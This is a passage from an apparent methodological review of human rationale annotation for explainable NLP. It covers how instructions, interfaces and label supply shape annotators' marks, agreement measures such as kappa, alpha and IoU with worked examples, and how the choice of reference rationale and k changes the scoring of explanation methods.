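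Chiang and Lee also used Cohen's kappa to measure how much workers agreed. Three workers make three pairs, so agreement within an instruction is the average of three kappas per text. To compare two instructions, they paired each worker under one with each worker under the other, which gives nine kappas per text.

On SST-2, workers agreed most when they used the removal test. Workers given the other instructions agreed much less, and providing examples didn't raise their agreement, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that four examples show how long a rationale should be but not how to choose between phrases. A worker can copy the length of *a psychological masterpiece* from an example and still have to decide which phrase to mark in the next sentence.

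Agreement between different instructions was mostly poor, especially between either set of examples and the other instructions. The removal test, however, had fair agreement with most of the others. Chiang and Lee think this is because the words that pass the test tend to be a subset of the words people mark under a vague request.

Most of these agreement results did not hold on CoS-E, where kappas were generally higher. The researchers suggest this may be because the questions are shorter and people agree more on common sense than on films. The evidence that a removal test makes people more consistent therefore comes from one set of 100 sentences.

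### Why some instructions matter and others don't

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both tried small changes to a vague request, and these had no clear effect on how much people marked in either experiment. The large differences in how much people marked came from dragging in one experiment and from the examples and the removal test in the other.

The low agreement between Chiang and Lee's vague instructions is also weaker evidence of a wording effect than it looks, because workers who read the same vague instruction did not agree well either. We should therefore expect low agreement across instructions even if the wording has no effect. Sullivan and colleagues had 18 people per wording, enough to separate the effect of wording from disagreement between individuals, and their vague wordings gave almost the same result.

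There is good evidence that changing the interface has a large effect, because Sullivan and colleagues changed only whether annotators could drag, and the median fell by 60 per cent. Rewording a vague request seems to have little effect. Giving annotators an operational definition may have a large one, but two other results complicate that conclusion.

In the same experiment, annotators given the generalising wording could test each word or phrase by considering whether it would suggest the same sentiment in another review. Yet their annotations had a correlation of 0.94 with those collected under the neutral wording, no lower than for most other pairs of wordings, probably because the test rules out very little. *Worst*, *bad* and *delightful* would suggest the same sentiment in almost any review, so people who apply the test mark much the same words as people who don't.

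The generalising wording did have an effect where its test and ordinary judgement give different answers. One reviewer writes that "you'll be glad I didn't say too much", which sounds positive out of context but isn't a comment on the film. Eleven of the 18 people given the generalising wording marked *you'll be*, nearly always along with *glad*. Three to five people marked *you'll be* under each of the neutral, recommendation and "everything" wordings. An effect on a few phrases hardly changes a correlation over more than 2,000 words.

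Jakobsen and colleagues reused Chiang and Lee's wording of the removal test for their own CoS-E annotations because they wanted short, precise rationales. But their annotators marked 33.0 per cent of the words, compared with 20 per cent in Chiang and Lee's study. That is about the share Chiang and Lee's workers had marked under the vague "word, support" instruction. It was also the highest share in Jakobsen and colleagues' three datasets, even though only CoS-E used the removal test.

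Several things could explain the difference:

- Chiang and Lee selected questions with an unambiguous answer and told workers what it was. Jakobsen and colleagues used a harder set of questions and let people choose the answer. They suggest that people marked more when they had no clear reason for their choice.
- Chiang and Lee's workers had passed a trial and saw a 0 or 1 for every word. Jakobsen and colleagues' annotators had no such trial, did about ten items each, and clicked only on the words they wanted to mark.
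- Jakobsen and colleagues illustrated the task with the question "Where do you find the most amount of leafs?" and marked four of its nine words, or 44 per cent. If annotators follow examples as readily as Chiang and Lee found, this picture may have worked against the request for short rationales.

The example seems an especially plausible cause, but nobody has tested it separately. The result at least means that copying a sentence from someone else's instructions is not enough to reproduce the annotations, since the sentence's effect also depends on the examples, texts, interface and annotators.

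The removal test works poorly when a text contains more than one good reason for the label. If a reviewer calls a film one of the best of the year and a masterpiece, deleting *best* leaves *masterpiece*, and most readers would be just as sure that the review is positive. A strict annotator could therefore mark neither word. In practice people probably apply the test loosely, and Chiang and Lee required at least one mark, but strict and loose annotators would still mark different words.

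Asking why one label applies rather than another can also lead annotators to leave words out. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) collected rationales for 100 short biographies of people in five medical occupations. Annotators explained either why a biography describes, say, a surgeon, or why it describes a surgeon rather than a physician. They marked an average of four words when the question named an alternative and eight when it didn't. In one surgeon's biography, they marked *medical degree* only when there was no alternative, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too.

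The difference may not come entirely from the question, because Eberle and colleagues also changed part of the guidelines and added a selection round, with clear guidelines, only for the version with an alternative. Still, the difference fits the other results. An instruction changes what people mark when it excludes words they would otherwise have chosen and they apply it. A comparison with another occupation excludes everything the two occupations have in common, and a removal test excludes most function words, but replacing "support" with "critical for predicting" excludes no particular words.

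Eberle and colleagues found that annotators agreed about as well across the two questions as within each one, with cross-question kappas between 0.4 and 0.73, depending on the occupation. They concluded that the choice of words does not necessarily differ between the questions. But kappa can be fairly high even when one person marks twice as much as another. Suppose Anna marks eight words in a 60-word biography and Ben marks four of those. Their kappa is 0.63, although Ben has left out half of what Anna considered evidence. The similar kappas suggest that people kept to the same core words, but they don't mean the two sets of rationales are interchangeable.

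### All the evidence or enough of it

Comprehensive rationales include all the evidence for the label, but Sullivan and colleagues' results suggest that asking annotators for everything isn't enough to get them. Their "everything" wording has "ALL" in capitals, and their recommendation wording asks only for the most important words. Yet these two had the highest correlation of any pair of wordings, at 0.95 with 18 people per group and 0.65 with three.

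This seems to contradict the results of DeYoung and colleagues, who obtained much fuller film-review rationales than the original ones. But they changed much more than a word. They paid by the hour and checked trial reviews first, whereas the original annotators had been free to skim. Sullivan and colleagues' recommendation wording borrows one sentence from the original project but omits the permission to skim. The trial reviews, the hourly pay or the lack of permission to skim could each explain the fuller rationales, and no experiment has varied them separately.

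Jakobsen and colleagues also asked annotators to mark all the words that showed evidence of the chosen sentiment. On SST-2, they marked 29.6 per cent of the words. Chiang and Lee's workers, who had to judge each word but weren't asked to find all the evidence, marked 36 per cent. Asking for all the evidence therefore doesn't guarantee that annotators find it all. The comparison doesn't show that asking for everything makes people mark less, because the annotators, sentences and interfaces were all different.

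For CoS-E, Jakobsen and colleagues avoided the word "evidence". An annotator asked for evidence that the answer to the question about leaves is "forest" might look for a reason why forests have more leaves than fields. The question contains no such reason, only words such as *leafs* that point to the answer. In a film review, the words that justify the label are usually also the writer's reasons for the opinion, so asking for evidence causes less confusion.

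### Supplied and chosen labels

Some studies told annotators the correct label (Chiang and Lee; Eberle et al.), while others let them choose the label themselves (Sullivan et al.; Jakobsen et al.). Supplying the label means that every rationale explains the label the researcher cares about, and none is wasted because the annotator chose a different one.

The disadvantage is that annotators may have to defend a judgement they don't share. In Jakobsen and colleagues' data, all six annotators chose the same label for 58 per cent of the SST-2 sentences, 44 per cent of the DynaSent customer reviews and 32 per cent of the CoS-E questions. For the rest, at least one of the six would have disagreed with any label the researchers supplied.

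Supplying the label is much less of a problem when the texts are clear and there are few options. Sullivan and colleagues' participants chose between two labels and were almost unanimous, so supplying the label would rarely have contradicted anyone. Jakobsen and colleagues also offered "no sentiment", which gives people more room to disagree.

When annotators choose the label themselves, researchers usually have to discard some of the rationales. When Brandl and Eberle reused the SST-2 rationales from Jakobsen and colleagues, they kept only those from people who had chosen the correct label. This is reasonable, since a rationale for "negative" can't serve as the reference for "positive". But the remaining people all read the sentence in the expected way, so their agreement may make the text look clearer than it was to the whole group.

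Eberle and colleagues raise a more basic concern about asking annotators to explain a label they have been given. They describe human rationales as a "filtered aftermath of human reasoning", which justifies an outcome after the fact and may not match how the person would have reached it. The concern also applies to annotators who choose their own label, because they too mark the words afterwards, but they have at least made the decision themselves. Annotators who are given the label can search directly for words that fit it, and may never notice that the text was ambiguous.

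None of these studies shows how much the choice matters. The two sets of SST-2 rationales that Brandl and Eberle used can't settle it, because they differ in more than the source of the label. A simple, direct test would give all annotators the same texts and interface and randomly assign who sees the label.

### Evidence for the rejected label

Most instructions ask only for evidence that supports the label, even though many reviews are mixed. In the second phase of their experiment, Sullivan and colleagues asked some of the 125 participants to mark the evidence for their label and then the evidence for the opposite label. They call the result a two-sided rationale.

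The median participant marked between 10.3 and 12.9 per cent of the words as evidence for the chosen label and between 3.5 and 4.8 per cent as evidence against it, depending on the wording. A rationale that marks only supporting evidence therefore leaves out a fair amount of text that people consider relevant to the decision. Readers of such a rationale can't tell whether an unmarked word is neutral or evidence for the other label.

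The generalising wording mattered more here. One reviewer warns fans of the actor Michael Madsen that he appears for only a few minutes. Seven people in each of the neutral and recommendation groups marked *Madsen fans* as evidence that the review might be positive. Only two did so with the generalising wording, presumably because one actor's name is unlikely to indicate anything about other films.

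People sometimes marked the same word as evidence for both the positive and the negative label. At least 72 per cent of participants did this at least once with the generalising and recommendation wordings. In a review that calls the story "not very interesting", 12 or 13 of the 18 people in each of these groups marked that phrase as negative evidence, and two or three also marked *interesting* as positive evidence. Both choices make sense, since *interesting* is a positive word and *not* reverses it, but a list with a single yes or no for each word can't record both.

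Two-sided rationales could also help to judge methods such as Gradient and LIME, which can give a high score to a word that counts against the model's predicted label. A researcher could check whether a high-scoring word is evidence for the other label or is irrelevant, like *the*.

The main obstacle is the time annotation takes. Sullivan and colleagues found that choosing a label and marking one-sided rationales took about 2.5 times as long as choosing the label alone, and with two-sided rationales it took about 3.8 times as long. In the same annotation time, a researcher who collects two-sided rationales can cover only about two-thirds as many texts as one who collects one-sided rationales.

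## How far annotators agree

When two people mark different words in the same review, an explanation method that matches one of them may not match the other. Researchers therefore measure how well annotators agree. Published agreement scores for rationales range from about 0.2 to almost 0.9, partly because studies use different tasks and different measures.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of words that two annotators either both marked or both left unmarked. It is nearly always high, because annotators leave most words unmarked. Participants in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment often marked about 12 per cent of the words. Two people who each marked that many at random would still agree on 79 per cent of the words.

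Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the chance agreement. If one annotator marks a share *a* of the words and the other marks a share *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose Anna and Ben each mark three words in a 20-word sentence, with two in common. They agree on 18 words (the two that both marked and the 16 that neither marked), so raw agreement is 0.90. Each marked 15 per cent of the words, so chance agreement is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

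Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words that both people marked by the number that at least one of them marked. Anna and Ben marked four different words between them and agreed on two, so their IoU is 0.50. IoU ignores words that neither person marked, but like token F1, it does not correct for chance agreement. This lack of correction is one reason Brandl and Eberle use kappa instead of F1.

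Carla now marks eight words in the same sentence, including all the words that Anna and Ben marked. The table compares her with Anna and adds two annotators, Dan and Eve, who mark only two words each.

| Pair | Words marked | Words in common | Raw agreement | Kappa | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben | 3 and 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Anna and Carla | 3 and 8 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
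| Dan and Eve | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Carla marks every word that Anna marks and differs only in marking more. Their kappa is 0.42, the highest possible when one person marks three of 20 words and the other marks eight. Dan and Eve score slightly higher, although each leaves out half of the words the other marks. We can't tell from kappa alone whether two people disagree about which words matter or about how much text to include.

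Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs, counted across all words, who made different decisions about the same word. *D*ₑ is the share that would differ if we paired decisions at random from the whole pool. If *m* of the *n* decisions in the pool are marks, *D*ₑ = 2*m*(*n* − *m*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)).

Comparing Anna, Ben and Carla in pairs on each of 20 words gives 60 comparisons. They disagree in 12, so the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is 0.20. The three annotators made 60 decisions in total and marked the word in 14 of them, so the disagreement expected by chance, *D*ₑ, is 2 × 14 × 46 / (60 × 59), or 0.364. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.364, or 0.45. Because alpha pools everyone's marks, it is slightly lower than kappa when annotators mark different amounts. For Anna and Carla alone, alpha is 0.39.

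### Film reviews

Sullivan and colleagues' participants agreed almost perfectly on labels but poorly on rationales. Alpha for the labels was 1.0 in every condition for six of the ten reviews, and never fell below 0.8 for the other four. When participants could drag to select text and marked evidence for only one label, the average alpha for rationales over the ten reviews was between 0.28 and 0.35, depending on the condition. When they also marked evidence for the label they had rejected, alpha for that evidence was lower, at 0.19 to 0.26.

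Agreement depended heavily on the text. Across the six wordings in the first phase, alpha ranged from 0.46 to 0.62 for one of the short reviews and from 0.12 to 0.22 for one of the long ones. A long review has more passages that an annotator could reasonably mark or leave out.

Differences in how much people marked explain only part of the disagreement, so people must also have chosen different words. With the recommendation wording, the lower and upper quartiles for the share of words marked were 8.8 and 18.2 per cent. If two people marked those amounts and the larger selection included all of the smaller one, their alpha would be about 0.60, twice what the researchers measured.

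### Hate speech

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known collection of hate speech rationales. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. Two or three workers then highlighted the parts of each hateful or offensive post that justified its label. These workers had not always labelled the post themselves, so some may have had to justify a label they would not have chosen.

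Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46, and later papers differ on what it measures. Mihaila lists it beside agreement figures for rationales and attributes the modest value to annotators focusing on different cues in the text.

However, the 0.46 reported by Mathew and colleagues is almost certainly agreement on the labels, though they do not say so outright. In their paper, the figure directly follows the description of how the majority vote decided the label. They also call it much higher than the agreement in two earlier hate speech datasets, one of which has no rationales according to their own comparison table. The figure therefore can't be used to judge whether Mihaila's 0.84 for film-review rationales is unusually high.

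Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, report an alpha of 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales in HateXplain. This reverses the pattern in the film reviews, where people agreed far more on labels. One likely reason is that hateful language is hard to distinguish from offensive language, while the offending words are often obvious. In one post about immigration, all three annotators marked *immigration*, *islamic*, *progressives* and *globalists*, but two called the post hate speech and the third called it offensive.

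Agreement is higher in HateBRXplain, a collection of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, with an alpha of 0.75 for labels and 0.62 for rationales. Two experts annotated it, choosing between only two labels. Muscato and colleagues also measured the overlap between annotators' rationales and found an IoU of 0.35 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. The first figure is presumably for HateXplain and the second for HateBRXplain, but the paper prints the name HateBRXplain for both.

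### Pairs of sentences

The task in e-SNLI, judging how one sentence relates to another, is called natural language inference. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduces LiveNLI, a dataset with at least ten annotations for each of 122 sentence pairs. The researchers chose most of the pairs because earlier annotators had disagreed about the label. Annotators chose one or more labels, explained their choice in writing and highlighted the words most important to the explanation.

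Alpha for the highlights was only 0.22. Among annotators who chose the same label, it was between 0.25 and 0.31, so disagreement about the label explains little of the disagreement about highlights. In one sentence pair, everyone agreed that "A cause for fan excitement can be wrecks" follows from a sentence saying that wrecks excite fans, but alpha for the highlights was 0.08. When one sentence restates another, nearly every word supports the label, and annotators have little reason to choose some words over others.

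Annotators agreed more when the two sentences had the same structure and differed in only a few words. One pair has *metaphor* in the first sentence and *simile* in the second. Three annotators highlighted exactly those two words, yet each chose a different label, because they disagreed about whether a metaphor is a kind of simile. Annotators who agree on a rationale therefore may not have reasoned in the same way.

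Asking for "words" rather than "words and phrases" seems to raise agreement, at least among people who have to click each word. Jiang and colleagues suspected that their interface had added noise by letting people drag across whole clauses, and they cite Sullivan and colleagues as showing that agreement rises when people have to click. But alpha among people who had to click was 0.38 when the instructions asked for "words" and only 0.29 when they asked for "words and phrases", which was no better than for people who could drag.

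The highest published figure comes from *LITEX* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind labels in e-SNLI. Two annotators highlighted the evidence in 201 items and reached an IoU of 0.889 with each other. Their IoU with the original e-SNLI highlights was 0.659 for one and 0.712 for the other. If two people mark the same number of words, an IoU of 0.889 means that about 94 per cent of their words match, while 0.659 and 0.712 correspond to about 79 and 83 per cent.

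These two annotators saw the label and a written explanation before they marked anything. If the explanation is that tall and short are not the same, the words to highlight are obvious. Their agreement of 0.889 shows that people can reliably find the words an explanation refers to, but not that they would pick the same words without one, which is what a reference rationale usually requires.

### Comparing the figures

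The table lists these results alongside those for two datasets that Brandl and Eberle used. One is their own set of climate claims. The other is RaFoLa, a collection of 989 news articles in which annotators looked for signs of forced labour. Two people annotated 100 of the articles, and only one person annotated each of the rest.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Agreement on labels | Agreement on rationales | Measure for rationales |
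|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveNLI | At least 10 | – | 0.22 | Alpha |
| Film reviews (Sullivan and colleagues) | 18 per condition | 0.8–1.0 (alpha) | 0.28–0.35 | Alpha |
| Climate claims | 3, personally instructed | – | 0.36 | Kappa |
| HateXplain | 2–3 | 0.42 (alpha) | 0.49 | Alpha |
| HateBRXplain | 2 experts | 0.75 (alpha) | 0.62 | Alpha |
| RaFoLa | 2, on 100 articles | 0.81 (F1) | 0.73 | IoU |
| e-SNLI, highlighted again for *LITEX* | 2, who saw an explanation | Label supplied | 0.89 | IoU |

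The figures at the bottom of the table use IoU, which does not correct for chance, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. The two datasets with the most annotators per text also have the lowest agreement. The number of annotators need not be the cause, because alpha averages over pairs. Researchers who want to study disagreement recruit many annotators and often choose difficult texts, whereas those who want a clean dataset tend to train a few.

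### What averaging more annotators achieves

A researcher whose annotators disagree can average the marks of more people. The Spearman–Brown formula, which comes from psychological testing, estimates how much this helps:

*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between two individual annotators, and *r*ₖ is the expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups of *k* annotators. For yes/no marks, alpha is close to *r* when annotators mark similar amounts.

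If *r* is 1/3, near the top of the range for the film reviews, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between groups of three and 0.90 between groups of 18. These predictions are close to the correlations between groups with different wordings, which were 0.56 to 0.65 with three people and 0.91 to 0.95 with 18.

This is a rough calculation that Sullivan and colleagues did not make. It assumes that every pair of annotators is equally similar, that annotators depart from the common pattern independently, and that the wording has no effect. It also uses an alpha averaged over separate reviews to predict correlations across all ten reviews together. The fit is imperfect, since the results for groups of 18 imply an *r* between 0.36 and 0.51, somewhat higher than the measured alphas.

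Even so, the calculation supports the earlier finding that the wording of a vague request matters little. Groups given different wordings correlated at least as well as we would expect from groups given the same wording. The interface matters more. Groups of 18 who had to click correlated at only 0.84 and 0.76 with the group who could drag, below the 0.90 we would expect from disagreement between individuals.

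The next table applies the formula to three of the measured alphas.

| Alpha between single annotators | Groups of 3 | Groups of 10 | Groups of 18 | People needed to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (LiveNLI) | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 32 |
| 0.33 (film reviews) | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 18 |
| 0.49 (HateXplain) | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 10 |

Most datasets have three or fewer annotators per text. With an *r* of 1/3 between annotators, the average of three annotators would correlate with the average of the whole population of annotators at about √0.60, or 0.77. An explanation method that reproduced the population's judgement perfectly would therefore score only 0.77 against the average of three annotators, and 0.58 against a single annotator.

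Averaging removes only the differences between annotators. If an interface leads everyone to mark whole phrases, a group of 18 will do so more consistently than a group of three. The formula counts anything annotators have in common as reliable, including shared mistakes.

### Error or legitimate variation

Researchers disagree about whether to correct low agreement or keep it as information. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a benchmark of hate speech rationales in three languages, treats high consistency as crucial. Agreement in the first rounds was 61 to 80 per cent. The researchers then raised it by holding guidance sessions and having the annotators mark the dataset again.

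If those percentages are raw agreement, initial agreement was poor, since two people who each mark a quarter of the words at random would agree on 62.5 per cent of all the words on average. If they are kappas expressed as percentages, initial agreement was good.

Muscato and colleagues, by contrast, treat variation in labels and rationales as reflecting different perspectives, and argue that imposing the majority's view may silence the people best placed to notice subtle harm. They acknowledge that some of the variation is noise from mistakes, unreliable annotators or a badly designed task. Sullivan and colleagues also warn that pushing for consistency may exclude diverse opinions.

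Some annotations are plainly mistakes, such as the empty answers and random marks Chiang and Lee found among crowd workers. The labels contain errors too. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a classifier disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in hate speech detection reviewed these posts and judged 335 problematic. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group.

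This review probably doesn't give a fair estimate of the error rate, because the two researchers looked only at posts where the classifier disagreed with the label. Some of the problems they list, such as an inconsistent boundary between hateful and offensive posts, may be differences of judgement rather than errors. But wrongly labelling a hateful post "normal" is especially harmful for rationales, because HateXplain's annotators did not have to highlight anything in normal posts, so the post has no reference rationale.

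Asking annotators for their reasons is a better way to separate mistakes from legitimate differences. Jiang and colleagues included 12 sentence pairs on which all the original annotators had agreed, intending to filter out anyone who gave a different label. One pair asks whether thousands of people come to see some wax models, given that the models are on display in a museum. Most people answered that the text doesn't say, but others reasoned that museums generally attract many visitors, so the statement was probably true. The researchers found such answers legitimate, which meant that filtering by the original label would have removed careful annotators.

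*LITEX* also suggests that people often have different reasons for the same label. It sorts explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as reasoning from the meaning of a word or from general knowledge. Of 1,002 e-SNLI items, 61.2 per cent had explanations of more than one type, even though all the explanations for an item supported the same label. The length of the highlights varied with the type of reasoning and was greatest for explanations based on sentence structure, which makes sense because the evidence is the whole sentence. Two people who highlight different amounts may therefore both be marking the right words for their own argument.

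Written explanations can also suggest that annotators highlighted too much. In LiveNLI, annotators' explanations mentioned, on average, only 57 per cent of the words they had highlighted. Many had highlighted entire clauses but discussed only a few of the words. The rest may be useful context, but the instructions asked only for the words most important to the explanation. At least some of the disagreement over highlights therefore concerns words that the annotators themselves did not think worth mentioning.

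The location of disagreements is also informative, because careless marks should be scattered fairly evenly through a text. In the review that warns Michael Madsen's fans not to "be drawn into this", between three and eight people in each of 15 groups of 18 marked *don't* as evidence for their label, while no more than four in any group marked any word of the next sentence. Disagreement was concentrated on the same debatable phrase across groups, so random carelessness can't be the main cause.

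This still doesn't show whether the same individuals would mark the warning again. Testing that would require the same person to mark the same text twice, and none of the agreement figures above comes from such a test. The second round of *X-MuTeST* doesn't count as one, because its annotators received new guidance between rounds.

Having people annotate the same texts twice would show how much of their disagreement comes from stable personal differences and how much from inconsistency. Suppose different people's marks correlate at 0.33, while the same person's marks correlate at 0.80 between rounds. In a simple model, 33 per cent of the variation in marks is then common to everyone, 47 per cent is stable but personal, and 20 per cent is inconsistency. If the correlation between rounds were only 0.40, the personal share would fall to 7 per cent and inconsistency would rise to 60 per cent.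 The rounds would need to be far enough apart that people could not remember their earlier marks.

Annotators who mark the same words twice can still be wrong. Someone who thinks every negative word counts as evidence, even in a plot summary, will make the same mistake both times. Researchers could catch this by showing annotators their own and other people's marks and asking which they would defend. Guidance sessions remove errors when they lead people to withdraw marks they can't defend. If people give up marks they still consider right, agreement rises just as much, but only because they have learned what the researchers prefer.

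## Combining annotations and scoring a method against them

When annotators disagree, a researcher has to decide which of their marks an explanation method should match. That choice, and how she scores the match, can change which method ranks highest, even if the annotations and the model stay the same.

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla each mark the evidence that this 12-word review is negative: "This is the worst movie I have seen, with dreadful acting throughout." Anna marks *worst* and *dreadful*. Ben marks *worst movie* and *dreadful acting*. Carla marks *worst movie I have seen* and *dreadful acting*.

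### Five ways to combine rationales

| Rule | Reference rationale in the example | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection: words that everyone marked | *worst*, *dreadful* | Every word that even one person left out |
| Majority: words that most people marked | *worst*, *movie*, *dreadful*, *acting* | Minority choices, and the size of each majority |
| Union: words that anyone marked | All seven of Carla's words | How many people chose each word |
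| Average: the share of people who marked each word | 1 for *worst* and *dreadful*, 0.67 for *movie* and *acting*, 0.33 for *I*, *have* and *seen*, 0 for the rest | Which words each person marked together |
| Best match: the one annotator closest to the method | Anna's, Ben's or Carla's rationale, depending on the method | Everyone else's rationale |

Adding annotators can only shrink the intersection and enlarge the union. A single careless annotator who marks only *the* can empty the intersection, and the union includes every word that anyone marked by mistake.

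A majority vote is less sensitive to one bad annotator, but it counts each word separately and doesn't account for how the words fit together. Suppose three people justify a positive label, one by marking the praise for the acting, another the praise for the script, and the third the praise for the music. No word gets two votes, so the reference rationale is empty even though all three gave a good reason.

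The meaning of "majority" can also vary within a dataset. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* includes a word in the reference if at least half of the annotators who supplied a rationale marked it. In HateXplain posts with three rationales, a word needs two votes, but in posts with two rationales it needs one, so the "majority" is the same as the union.

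Averaging keeps the strength of agreement. Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' marks in HateXplain and converted the averages into weights that sum to 1, which they used as a target when training a model's attention:

*g*ᵢ = exp(*a*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*a*ⱼ / τ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the share of annotators who marked word *i*, and the temperature, τ, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the words with the most votes. With τ = 1, *worst* gets a weight of 0.15 in the example and an unmarked word such as *this* gets 0.05. Lowering τ to 0.2 separates them much better, at 0.40 and 0.003, but the weight of *seen*, which only Carla marked, falls to 0.01. A low temperature therefore partly defeats the purpose of averaging, because it gives almost no weight to words that only a minority marked.

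Chiang and Lee calculated a method's kappa with each of three annotators and kept the highest. This compares the method with a rationale that a real person gave, so a method isn't penalised for finding only one of several good reasons. But adding annotators can raise the score and never lower it, and matching one eccentric annotator counts as much as matching all three.

### Token F1 and the choice of k

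If *S* is the set of words that top-k selection keeps and *R* is the reference rationale, then

precision = |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*S*|

recall = |*S* ∩ *R*| / |*R*|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|*S* ∩ *R*| / (|*S*| + |*R*|)

Precision is the share of the words the method selects that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference words that the method selects. When the method selects as many words as the reference contains, precision, recall and F1 are equal.

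Researchers usually take k from the length of the human rationales. Mathew and colleagues took the top five words of every post, because their annotators marked about 5.5 of the 23 tokens in an average post. Chiang and Lee averaged the lengths of the three rationales for each text and rounded down, which would give a k of 4 for the review above. For one of its scores, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) sets k to the exact length of each text's reference rationale.

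Suppose method P ranks *worst*, *dreadful*, *the* and *with* highest, in that order, and method Q ranks *worst*, *movie*, *acting* and *seen* highest. The table gives their token F1 scores. The best-match score is the highest F1 with any one annotator.

| Reference | P, k = 2 | Q, k = 2 | P, k = 4 | Q, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection (2 words) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Majority (4 words) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
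| Union (7 words) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Best match | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

With the intersection as ground truth and k set to its length, 2, P gets a perfect score and Q scores only 0.5. With the majority and k set to 4, Q scores 0.75 and P scores 0.5. The ranking changes because P is good at finding the two words everyone agrees on, while Q is better at finding the phrases around them.

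Changing either the reference or k alone can reverse the ranking of P and Q. When k is 4, P scores higher than Q against the intersection but lower against the majority. With the best match as the reference, P scores higher than Q when k is 2 but lower when k is 4.

When k is set from the human average, anything that leads annotators to mark more text also requires each method to select more words. When k rises from 2 to 4, P must select two more words and picks *the* and *with*. A method whose top few words are excellent can therefore score lower than one whose middle-ranked words are better, just because an interface or an example encouraged annotators to include more context.

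Longer rationales also raise the scores that methods get by chance, an effect that complicated the comparison of age groups. On SST-2, Chiang and Lee's workers marked 21 per cent of the words with the removal test and 45 per cent with the long examples. For a method that picks words at random, this change of instructions alone would raise token F1 from about 0.21 to about 0.45.

Using one k for a whole dataset also limits the F1 a method can reach, because rationales vary in length. The highest possible F1 on a text with *r* marked words is 2 × min(k, *r*) / (k + *r*). If k is 4, even a perfect ranking scores only 0.67 on a text with two or eight marked words. In e-SNLI, annotators marked four words on average, with a standard deviation of three, so mismatches between k and *r* are common.

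Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, tested how k affects comparisons on e-SNLI. They point out that Attanasio and colleagues (2022) found closer agreement with people for methods that alter the text, such as LIME, than for gradient-based methods, while Atanasova and colleagues (2020) found the reverse. Researchers had also used values of k from 1 to 11, often without checking whether the choice mattered.

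Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and explained its outputs with six methods. When k, the number of top-ranked tokens selected, was small, LIME and Partition SHAP, which both alter the text, agreed best with the human rationales. The gradient methods needed a larger k to agree as well. Agreement generally rose with k. It must do so eventually, because any two methods agree perfectly once both select the whole sentence.

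The researchers then used each method's scores to set k, selecting every word that scored higher than both of its neighbours and above the sentence average. This rule selected an average of 4.5 words per sentence for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. The advantage of the leading methods disappeared, mainly because Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies gradients by the word embeddings improved.

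This rule removes the need for a human average, but it can never select two neighbouring words, such as *worst movie*, because they can't both score higher than each other. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture people's tendency to mark phrases. The experiment shows that k affects the comparison, but not that local peaks are the right words to select.

Reporting several values of k is a simpler solution. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) examines how removing attention layers from language models affects explanations of their outputs. It measures precision, recall and F1 with the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent of the input selected. This shows whether one method is better throughout or only at one cut-off. However, the human rationales come from only four annotators, who each marked eight texts per dataset, so the scores are likely to be imprecise at every cut-off.

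### Matching spans

Token F1 treats a rationale as a set of separate words. Intersection over union (IoU) F1, as DeYoung and colleagues defined it for ERASER, compares spans, or unbroken runs of words. A predicted span counts as a match if its IoU with any reference span is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted spans that match, recall is the share of reference spans that have a match, and IoU F1 combines the two as token F1 does.

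In the example, the majority reference has two spans, *worst movie* and *dreadful acting*. With k = 4, P selects *the worst* and *with dreadful*. Each shares one word with a reference span, and the two spans together cover three words, so the IoU is 0.33 and neither matches. P scores 0, although half of its words are in the reference.

Q selects *worst movie*, *seen* and *acting*. The first is an exact match and the second matches nothing. *Acting* covers half of *dreadful acting*, so its IoU is exactly 0.5, but a match requires more than 0.5. Q has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an IoU F1 of 0.40. If an IoU of exactly 0.5 counted as a match, Q's F1 would double to 0.80.

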